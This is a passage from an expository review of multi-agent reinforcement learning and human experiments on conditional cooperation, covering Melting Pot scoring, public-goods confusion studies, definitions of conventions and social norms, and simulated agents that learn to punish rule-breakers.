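A researcher could inspect the network for the information the policy uses, for example by training a small second network to read the partner's past conduct from the agent's memory. If this worked, it would show that the agent stores the information, but not that the information affects what the agent does. To test that, the researcher would have to alter the stored record, for example by changing "has cleaned" to "hasn't cleaned", and see whether the agent behaves differently. Mao and colleagues chose a behavioural test partly because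 the decisions of modern agents remain hard to interpret even with full access to the network. The team that evolved reward networks for Clean Up in 2019 could interpret the weights directly, but those networks were tiny and contained the reward rather than the policy.

A simpler version of this test needs no special tools. If an agent's network has no memory and the agent can't see any trace or record of what its partners have done, it can't be responding to their past behaviour.

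### Melting Pot and its contest

Testing with unfamiliar partners is now the most organised of these methods. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that agents trained together can adapt so closely to one another that they seem to improve while becoming useless with other partners. Melting Pot is a suite of games, including Clean Up, Harvest and Coins, built to detect this. Agents may practise a game beforehand, but in the test they play it with partners they have never met. A game combined with a particular set of partners is called a scenario, and Du and colleagues point out that testers can create a new challenge by supplying new partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the first version, with about 85 scenarios, and there are now more than 250.

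Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on the suite. The organisers ran the final entries on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen, for 80 episodes each, or 20 for eight weaker entries. An entry's score was the average return of its own agents, rescaled so that 0 matched the worst of a set of earlier agents and 1 the best. The returns of the other agents didn't count, so an entry could score well in some scenarios by exploiting its partners.

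In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) investigated what explained the scores. The organisers had labelled every scenario by which of 16 things it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Where labels always appeared together, Tešić's team kept only one. They also removed any label that was not associated with lower scores, because a demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, convention following, teaching, time pressure, being a visitor, and "prosocial newcomers".

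They then estimated a profile for each entry, made up of seven abilities θ and a "base chance" ρ, all between 0 and 1. The expected score in a scenario is a product of seven factors, one for each label:

expected score = λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ₇

where λ is the entry's ability θ if the scenario has that label and ρ if it doesn't. Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95, a reciprocity of 0.6 and a forgiveness of 0.8. In a scenario that requires only those two abilities, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.37. In a scenario that requires none of the seven it is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. Because the factors multiply, a high ability can't make up for a missing one.

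The method estimates an entry's abilities from its scores. It starts by treating every value of each ability as equally likely and a high base chance as more likely than a low one. It then gives more weight to the values that would make the entry's actual scores probable. If an entry does much worse in scenarios labelled "reciprocity", its estimated reciprocity falls.

The highest-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, convention following and prosocial newcomers than some of the leaders. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure barely differed between entries. Tešić and colleagues also cite the organisers' report that the winner used hand-written rules tailored to each game. They conclude that the leading entries may have gained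 much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit. A high score on a broad test of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that an agent cooperates.

An "ability" in these profiles is a pattern in scores, and nobody checked recordings to see whether an entry with high reciprocity repaid good treatment in kind. The profiles also can't distinguish between labels that always appeared together, so the estimate for time pressure could just as well be called partner choice or ostracism, and the one for teaching could be called sanctioning. Some labels apply to only a few scenarios, so their estimates are uncertain.

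The test of the model's predictions was also easier than it sounds. The team averaged scores over blocks of five episodes, fitted the model to 80 per cent of the blocks and tested it on the rest. Blocks from the same scenario could appear in both sets, so the model did not have to predict scores in entirely new scenarios. It still predicted poorly for several entries, which the published profiles leave out.

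### People who "reciprocate" with computers

Experiments on people face the same problem. In Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's public-goods game, people gave more when others did, and many researchers have taken this as a sign of fairness or reciprocity. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, so that no other person benefited from what they gave. The participants divided into the same types as when people played with each other.

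Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, repeated the test with 845 people. Each stated their contributions in the same way as Fischbacher's participants, once for a group with three other people and once for a group with three computers. The researchers told them that the computers would contribute at random and that only the participant's own earnings were at stake. Of the participants, 76 per cent gave more when the other people gave more, and 69 per cent gave more when the computers did. Only 7 per cent matched other people's contributions and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should.

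The researchers' main explanation is confusion. Giving nothing always earns a player the most in this game, but many participants seem to think that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give. Someone who believes this would match others' contributions out of self-interest. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* supports this account with evidence from repeated games, where contributions usually decline. They declined most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could see what others gave, as one would expect if people were learning to make money.

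Burton-Chellew's team also consider that people may have such a strong habit of cooperating that they do it even with computers. They would then be acting like Mao's tall agent, which carries fruit across the desert for a partner that has gone.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, replied with experiments that gave participants more training. After the training, participants gave more to humans than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types differed between the two settings. The researchers concluded that social preferences play a crucial role when people play with other people, and suggested that social norms may explain most of what people give to computers.

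By Wang's own measure, no more than 4 per cent of participants misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 per cent of those in the second experiment still gave the wrong answer to the question used in 2016, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what others contribute. The two measures can differ because someone may know the best choice when the others' contributions are fixed, yet believe that their choice could influence the others. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang's study had no comparison group with the usual instructions, and that people still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang's team answered, in *Reply to Strømland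 et al.*, that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

### Removing one motive at a time

Playing with computers instead of people changes several things at once, and participants may wonder who receives the computers' money. In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) kept all group members human and removed one motive after another.

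| How the experimenters set the other members' contributions | What the participant responds to | Motives that could still explain matching |
|---|---|---|
| The members chose them | Their average | Reciprocity, conformity, dislike of inequality, confusion |
| Copied from people outside the group | Their average | Conformity, dislike of inequality, confusion |
| Drawn at random | Their average | Dislike of inequality, confusion |
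| Drawn at random | The average of three unrelated random numbers | Confusion |

"Confusion" here includes anchoring, in which any number a person has just seen influences their answer. In the bottom row, 41 per cent of the 191 participants gave more when the numbers were higher, even though responding to the numbers achieves nothing there, compared with 58 per cent in the top row.

Confusion and anchoring accounted for about two-thirds of the steepness of the rise in contributions, dislike of inequality for a quarter, conformity for a tenth and reciprocity for almost none. This calculation assumes that the separate effects can be added together. When different people took part in the top and bottom conditions, confusion and anchoring accounted for 59 per cent, or 45 per cent among those who understood the instructions well.

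If this is right, the typical participant who matches contributions is more like a guilty agent than an imitator, because they dislike ending up ahead and pay little attention to whether the others meant to be generous. A trained agent that reciprocates could then match the human data even though few of the participants acted for the same reason.

Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, found that people conditioned their contributions on others' contributions much less often when they had an easy way not to. They suspected that a form asking for a separate answer to every possible contribution by others leads people to think their answers should vary. They simplified the game to two players, explained it carefully, and let some participants choose a fixed or random contribution instead of filling in the form.

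| Participants who gave more when the number was higher | Had to fill in the form | Could avoid the form |
|---|---|---|
| The number was the partner's contribution | 65.0% | 39.7% |
| The number was random and meaningless | 28.6% | 4.6% |

People answering at random would be counted as matching about 5 per cent of the time, so the alternatives removed almost all the false cases. The difference between the rows is about 36 percentage points with the form and 35 without it, so both versions suggest that roughly a third of people really respond to their partner's contribution, although each figure is based on only 60 to 70 participants.

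Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, changed the payoffs instead, which is closer to Mao's method. They used the standard game and three others in which a player earns most by giving something. In one of these, the most profitable contribution is 7 tokens out of 20, whatever the others do. If the others average 3 tokens, a player who matches them earns £0.48 less than by giving 7, and each of the others earns £1.60 less.

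A confused person who follows a rule of doing as others do would still match what others give. The researchers looked at the quarter of participants who matched others almost exactly in the standard game. In the other games, most of them matched only when this benefited the group, and otherwise gave the amount that earned them the most. This is good evidence that most people in that quarter were not confused. The researchers think compliance with a social norm explains their matching better than dislike of inequality. This conflicts with Katuščák and Miklánek's estimates, but those are averages over all participants, not just the most consistent matchers.

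Some of what people give to computers may come from treating them as social partners, so a machine partner is not necessarily a neutral stand-in for "nobody". *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, using one-off games of trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It reports that people in Japan cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans, while Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how members behave rather than on whether they are human.

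Experiments on agents could use a control like the meaningless number, in which a researcher gives the agent a record of some other partner's behaviour in place of its own partner's and counts how often it still seems to reciprocate. An agent that ignores its partner will sometimes pass a loose test of reciprocity by chance. For example, an agent that flips a coin in every round to decide whether to cooperate will defect more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator in 41 per cent of pairs of ten-round games.

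## When can a pattern among simulated agents be called a social norm?

Fallucchi and colleagues think that many people who match others' contributions are following a social norm. Researchers also use the term for trained agents, for example when agents in a simulated field punish one another for planting berries of an unpopular colour. Philosophers who have defined social norms require more than regular behaviour and punishment, and some of their further requirements are hard to check for in an agent.

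### Regularities, conventions and social norms

A regularity is anything most members of a group do. For instance, people put up umbrellas when it rains, and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri points out in *Diagnosing Norms* that they do so regardless of what their neighbours do.

In a convention, each person's behaviour depends on what the others do. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still calls a view like his the received one. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. Drivers keep right because they want to avoid oncoming cars and expect other drivers to keep right. The police also punish anyone who drives on the left, but Lewis thinks this makes no important difference. If he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, whatever the police did.

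Lewis's full definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). It concerns a situation that keeps recurring in some population. A regularity is a convention there if:

1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. when all but one person follow it, everyone, including that person, would rather that the last person did too;
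5. the same would hold for some rival regularity that people couldn't follow at the same time.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

Social norms deal with situations in which people's interests conflict, although they could all gain by cooperating. According to Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, a rule for such a situation is a social norm if enough people know about it and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

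- They expect enough others to follow it.
- They believe that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people also need to believe that the others want them to and may punish or reward them.

The second condition, Bicchieri's normative expectations, uses "ought" in the sense of obligation. Someone dividing a cake ought to cut equal slices because they have an obligation to be fair. By contrast, drivers ought to keep to the right as a matter of prudence, because they might otherwise die.

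A social norm can exist even if nobody is seen following it. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. A recording would show people working alone in the dark, but not the norm of reciprocity that explains why.

In Bicchieri's account, people can follow a norm without thinking about it. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which may show only when circumstances change. Someone who tells the truth out of habit might start lying after discovering that everyone else lies, which would mean their honesty had always depended on other people's. Researchers could test whether an agent's behaviour depends on others' behaviour in this way without asking whether the agent has conscious beliefs.

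### A norm follower and a guilty agent

Bicchieri separates norm following from other motives by how a person would rank the four outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table compares her rankings with the ranking of an inequity-averse agent, using the payoffs from earlier sections. The agent has α = 1 and β = 0.75, and the high β gives it a strong "guilt" penalty for earning more than the other player.

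| | Both cooperate | Only this player defects | Only the partner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| Pure altruist | 2nd | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| Benevolent person | 1st | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |
| Norm follower | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |
| Inequity-averse agent | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |

The agent values the four outcomes at 2, −0.5, −8 and 0, so it ranks them in the same order as the norm follower. But its reward depends only on points, not on any rule or expectations.

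The norm follower, however, has this ranking only while the two conditions hold. Suppose the norm follower and the agent both learn that nobody in the group thinks people should cooperate, but that their current partner will cooperate anyway. The norm follower goes back to the selfish ranking and defects. The agent still cooperates, because it is still penalised just as heavily for being 6 points ahead. To identify a norm follower, an experimenter therefore has to change what the player expects while keeping the payoffs fixed.

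### Keeping apart in an orchard

McKee's agents with higher target angles kept slightly further from their neighbours in HarvestPatch, which is a weak regularity. For it to be a convention, an agent's reason to keep its distance would have to depend on the others keeping theirs. But if everyone else crowded into one patch, an agent would probably have even more reason to eat elsewhere. Crowding together wouldn't sustain itself as a rival regularity, so Lewis's fifth condition probably fails. Keeping apart would then be a regularity but not a convention, like carrying an umbrella when it rains.

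Lewis counts any settled division of land as a convention if each person wants some land to themselves and nobody finds it worth the trouble to take over someone else's. Agents in the orchard could meet the behavioural part of this test if each kept to one patch because the others were using the rest. The average distance between agents doesn't show whether they divided the orchard in this way.

A social norm could support restraint in the orchard, since each agent gains by taking more. But McKee's measurements don't show whether an agent's restraint depends on expecting restraint from others, and distances can't show whether the agents think they ought to hold back.

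### Cars that queue

Pal and colleagues' cars usually left a junction in the order they arrived, and they learned to obey arbitrary traffic signals.

The signals meet several of Lewis's conditions. A car that ignored them while the others obeyed would risk a crash, so each car does better by obeying them. The opposite reading of the signals would have worked equally well.

Whether queuing is a convention depends on the payoffs. On the one-lane bridge, the waiting car does better if the first car goes, since it can then cross second. Both cars do better when they follow "first come, first served" than when either breaks it.

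The economist Robert Sugden discusses cases where Lewis's fourth condition fails, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose two people want something that one of them already holds. If fighting does enough damage, they may settle on the rule that the holder keeps it. But the person who gives way would rather the holder had offered to share, so the condition isn't met. A driver who has to slow down to let someone merge is in a similar position if they would rather the other car had waited. Sugden still calls such rules conventions.

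The requirement of common knowledge is harder for cars to meet. Lewis says a child who conforms without reason is not party to the convention. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that Lewis expects participants to understand too much. An isolated people might believe theirs is the only possible language, but they would still be speaking it by convention. Burge considers their language conventional because a different one would have served them as well. On that view, the cars' signals can be a convention even though no car knows that the colours could have been reversed.

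While a simulated car is learning, it will come to stop at whichever signal the other cars stop at. Once training ends, its policy is fixed, and if researchers moved it to a group with the opposite convention, it might drive straight into crossing traffic. Unless the policy can adapt during an episode, other cars influence which signal it stops at only during training.

As for social norms, the only "ought" that applies to these cars is one of self-interest. Lewis argued that human conventions tend to become norms, because people notice that others want them to conform and reproach those who don't. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that rational agents could follow a convention without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. Pal's cars come close to being such agents.

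### Learning what the group punishes

Agents that punish one another look more like they are following a norm. The envious agents in Harvest are a poor example, because they fined whoever was ahead, whether or not that agent had broken a rule. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that punish the kinds of behaviour their group has punished before.

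Sixteen agents shared a field with 384 places where berries could grow. Berries were red, green or blue, and agents could replant a place in another colour. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Under the game's growth formula, a field of a single colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mixture. Half the agents got 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half had the same preference for green.

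The group had to settle on a colour, and each agent did better in the short run by eating than by planting. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and could turn grey when it ate, so the others could see which agents had been planting. Agents could also zap one another with a beam. The first zap froze the target for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps took 10 points from the target and removed it for 25 steps.

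Each agent had a second network, a classifier, that learned from a public record of every time one agent had another in range. It predicted whether a member of the group would zap in the situation the agent faced. The agent earned an extra 0.2 points if it zapped when the classifier predicted a zap, and lost 0.4 if it zapped when the classifier predicted none. The researchers thus built in a motive to punish whatever the group punished, but did not specify which colour that would be.

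Over 20 training runs, the leading colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and groups earned more than ordinary learners. The number of zaps hardly changed, so the improvement came from how agents used them. Agents that planted a different colour or ate without planting became more likely to be zapped than agents that planted the leading colour.

Many groups ended up with mostly blue fields, although no agent preferred blue. Replacing blue with red would have benefited eight agents and left the other eight with the same points per berry. But an agent that started replanting would have differed from the rest of the group and probably been punished for it. Vinitsky and colleagues think small accidents early in training, such as a tendency to plant blue, grew into settled patterns because agents copied one another's punishments.

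The team also ran a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. Over ten runs, groups with the classifier again did better. They gained less if each agent's classifier learned only from the zaps that agent saw.

When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, returns rose early and then fell. This may be because a classifier gets no more examples of a behaviour once punishment has stopped it, and so gradually stops identifying it as one the group punishes. In the main experiments, the researchers froze the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, so the patterns were stable partly because what each agent classified as punishable could no longer change.

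### A rule against a harmless berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) fixed the rules in advance and studied how agents learned to enforce and obey them. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries of 24 colours worth 4 points each. Food was plentiful, but pink berries were poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate one, any further berries it ate were worth only 1 point each. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the harm.

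The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating a pink berry marked an agent with a colour that only the others could see. In the third, eating one particular harmless berry had the same effect, and the researchers called this a "silly rule".

| Target of the zap | Change for the shooter | Change for the target | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
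| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Only the groups with rules learned to avoid the poison. They eventually earned more than the groups without rules, even though each punishment reduced the group's total.

For part of training, the populations with the pointless rule did best. The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with the pointless rule to 15 with only the useful one. Populations with the pointless rule did significantly better in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), although the sixth-period difference is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

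The researchers attribute this to practice. With two forbidden berries, more agents became marked early in training, so the others had more chances to learn how to chase and zap them. Swift punishment then taught agents to avoid both berries. When the team placed single agents in an empty room with one object at a time, those trained with the pointless rule were quicker to zap a marked agent and better at avoiding the poisonous berry.

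In populations with only the useful rule, more punishment in the first fifth of training was strongly correlated with less time spent poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). In populations with both rules, the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15).

This explanation requires that agents who learn to enforce one rule get better at enforcing another. The design made this easy because both offences left the same coloured mark on the offender. An agent could enforce both rules by learning to zap anyone with that mark, without seeing what they had eaten.

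### Which conditions do the punishing agents meet?

Vinitsky's agents have a conflict of interest, and their punishments give them a reason not to go against the group. Bicchieri thinks norms work similarly, by turning a conflict of interest into a situation where people want to do what others do. The classifier also stores something like knowledge of the rule, since it predicts which kinds of behaviour the group will punish.

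It is an open question whether the agents plant a colour because they expect others to plant it. A researcher could test this by putting a trained agent among agents that plant a different colour, keeping the threat of punishment the same, and seeing whether it switches to their colour.

The condition about obligation can't be assessed. The classifier predicts zaps, and an agent can learn to avoid zaps without any idea that others think it has done wrong. The classifier is also trained to classify the agents in view, so the agent has to learn about its own offences from the zaps it receives.

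Köster and colleagues' agents fit Bicchieri's definition less well. Food is plentiful and a poisonous berry harms the agent that eats it, so the rule doesn't resolve a conflict over the berries. Bicchieri's condition about sanctions also requires that those who might punish someone would prefer that person to conform. Judging by their rewards, these agents would prefer the opposite, because the first to zap a marked agent earns 15 points, nearly as much as four berries.

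Removing the punishment wouldn't show whether the agents had a sense of obligation. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (2022) suggests that one could measure how far people value a norm for its own sake by how little their compliance depends on outside rewards. But if a researcher switched off the punishment beam, agents with fixed policies might keep avoiding the harmless berry out of habit, while agents that were still learning would probably start eating it once they discovered that it brought 4 points and no punishment.

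### Is a pattern of punishment enough?

Vinitsky's team define a social norm less strictly, as a pattern of group behaviour backed by members' approval and disapproval. This definition lets researchers measure norms from recordings and use the same measure for people and machines. For example, if human drivers and self-driving cars honk at one another, researchers could study who honks at whom without deciding whether a car can disapprove.

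The thinner notion may also suit much human behaviour. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), argues that much enforcement is very simple. People tend to like what is familiar and often find unexpected events unpleasant, so someone who sees unusual behaviour may feel bad and become unfriendly without thinking of any rule. If Heyes is right, a definition that requires beliefs about obligation could exclude much of what people ordinarily call enforcing a norm.

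*Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (2023) considers the minimum requirements for a social norm. Female fruit flies that watch another female mate come to prefer males of the same colour as the one she mated with, and these preferences can spread and become local traditions. If conformity through social learning were sufficient, fruit flies would have norms. Requiring punishment as well might exclude the flies, but the envious agents in Harvest could qualify because their fines discouraged overharvesting.

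A definition based on punishment also leaves out norms that nobody enforces, and it can't distinguish between groups that punish the same behaviour for different reasons. Bicchieri describes how women might all wear a veil although most of them dislike it, because each believes the others consider it a religious duty. If they learned what the others really thought, the practice might end. Learning what others thought would not have that effect in a community where most people did consider the veil a duty, even if both communities punished the same behaviour.

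People also respond to the meaning of a punishment. *Punish and Voice* (2013) compared punishment, messages and a combination of the two in a public-goods game, and reports that punishment increases cooperation when it also signals a norm. Vinitsky's and Köster's agents can punish each other by zapping but can't communicate the reason.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, distinguish between a machine's response to what someone has done and a person's interpretation of that response as expressing a social obligation. They describe a 2019 experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or not, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants were told they were playing a bot. Other studies they review found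 that participants were more willing to exploit machines than people, and felt less guilty about it.

A person's sense of obligation can change while the partner's strategy stays the same. In a group made up entirely of simulated agents, only the researchers watching have been shown to see obligation in the responses. This is a good reason to say that Vinitsky's agents learned a shared pattern of punishment, and to reserve "social norm" for groups where there is evidence of what members expect of one another. The thinner notion, called a shared pattern, is still useful for measuring behaviour.

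### From simulated agents to people

Köster's team wanted to explain why human societies have so many rules about food, clothes and gestures that seem to serve no purpose. One possible explanation is that these rules give people practice in enforcement. They may also show who belongs to a group, or people may pass them on along with useful rules because they can't tell which are which. The simulation doesn't test these explanations against each other, and the team say that higher returns in the simulation aren't enough to conclude that such rules evolved because they provide practice in enforcement.

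Köster and colleagues also built in much of what a full explanation would have to account for. They chose which berries were forbidden and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how a tendency to punish would evolve.

Designers can also change a game when agents behave in inconvenient ways. In an earlier version of Vinitsky's field, agents rapidly recoloured berries so that others wouldn't mistake them for free riders. The researchers changed the rules so that eating was less likely to turn an agent grey when one colour dominated. This made agents' colours a better guide to their conduct, but it also removed a problem that the agents had been solving themselves, and people who want to avoid blame have no designer to remove it for them.

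Simulated groups are also often more uniform than human ones. Köster's 12 agents had separate networks but the same design and payoffs, and Pal's cars all shared a single network. The people in Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's public-goods experiment ranged from conditional contributors to free riders. Bicchieri expects people to differ in how many others must follow a norm before they will. If a few people stop following it, those who need the most others to comply may stop next, and then others. A group with identical rewards is a poor guide to when people would abandon a norm in this way.

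Researchers need evidence from people to support a claim about people. *Punish and Voice* paired an experiment on human participants with a simulation of the same three conditions. The simulation built an account of norm psychology into the agents' decisions to test whether they would behave like the participants. The study appropriately treats a match only as evidence that the account is plausible.

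Köster's explanation could be tested in a similar way. It requires that people who learn to enforce one rule become better at enforcing others. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examines the related question of whether people who watch others punish certain violations learn general rules they can apply to new ones. Evidence that they do would support one step in the explanation, but researchers would still need to show that adding a pointless rule helps a human group enforce a useful one.

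Even when human data exist, summaries can overstate how closely agents match people. In a January 2022 article for DeepMind, Koster and colleagues write that agents cleaning a river converged on "the same turn-taking solution as human players". In the Clean Up experiment, however, only the agents took turns clearly more than would be expected by chance. They also suggest that simulations might one day help to design tax codes, if the simulations become realistic enough. Tax design would depend on the size of people's response as well as its direction.

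### Plainer words for parameter values

Many of the human terms in this research refer to numbers that a designer chose. "Altruistic" usually means an SVO angle of 90 degrees. Under the weighted sum, an agent at this angle ranks the outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly as Bicchieri's pure altruist does, but only because its reward leaves out its own points. It therefore has no self-interest to set aside. McKee's "altruistic" agents did have self-interest, because the target formula still counted their own apples.

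Some versions of the SVO scale call −90 degrees "sadistic". An agent at that angle receives the negative of the others' average reward. The word suggests pleasure in suffering, but the formula refers only to points. The label is also an unreliable guide to behaviour, because an agent at −90 degrees and a selfish agent both defect every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Label | Setting | Plainer wording |
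|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 degrees | Rewarded only for its own points |
| Prosocial | 45 degrees, weighted sum | Rewarded equally for its own points and the others' average |
| Prosocial | 45 degrees, target | Penalised when its own points differ from the others' average |
| Altruistic | 90 degrees, weighted sum | Rewarded only for others' points |
| Altruistic | 90 degrees, target | Rewarded for its own points, but penalised for taking a share of the total |
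| Sadistic | −90 degrees, weighted sum | Rewarded when others lose points |
| Guilty | Positive β | Penalised for being ahead |
| Envious | Positive α | Penalised for being behind |

The plainer wording makes it easier to see that two "altruistic" agents may have different rewards. But it describes only the training reward, so researchers still have to test what the trained policy responds to.

Words for social behaviour need the same care. In Köster's game, a berry is "taboo" if agents are rewarded for zapping another agent that has eaten it. In Vinitsky's, "approval" means any occasion when an agent could have zapped another but didn't, even if only because it was busy eating.
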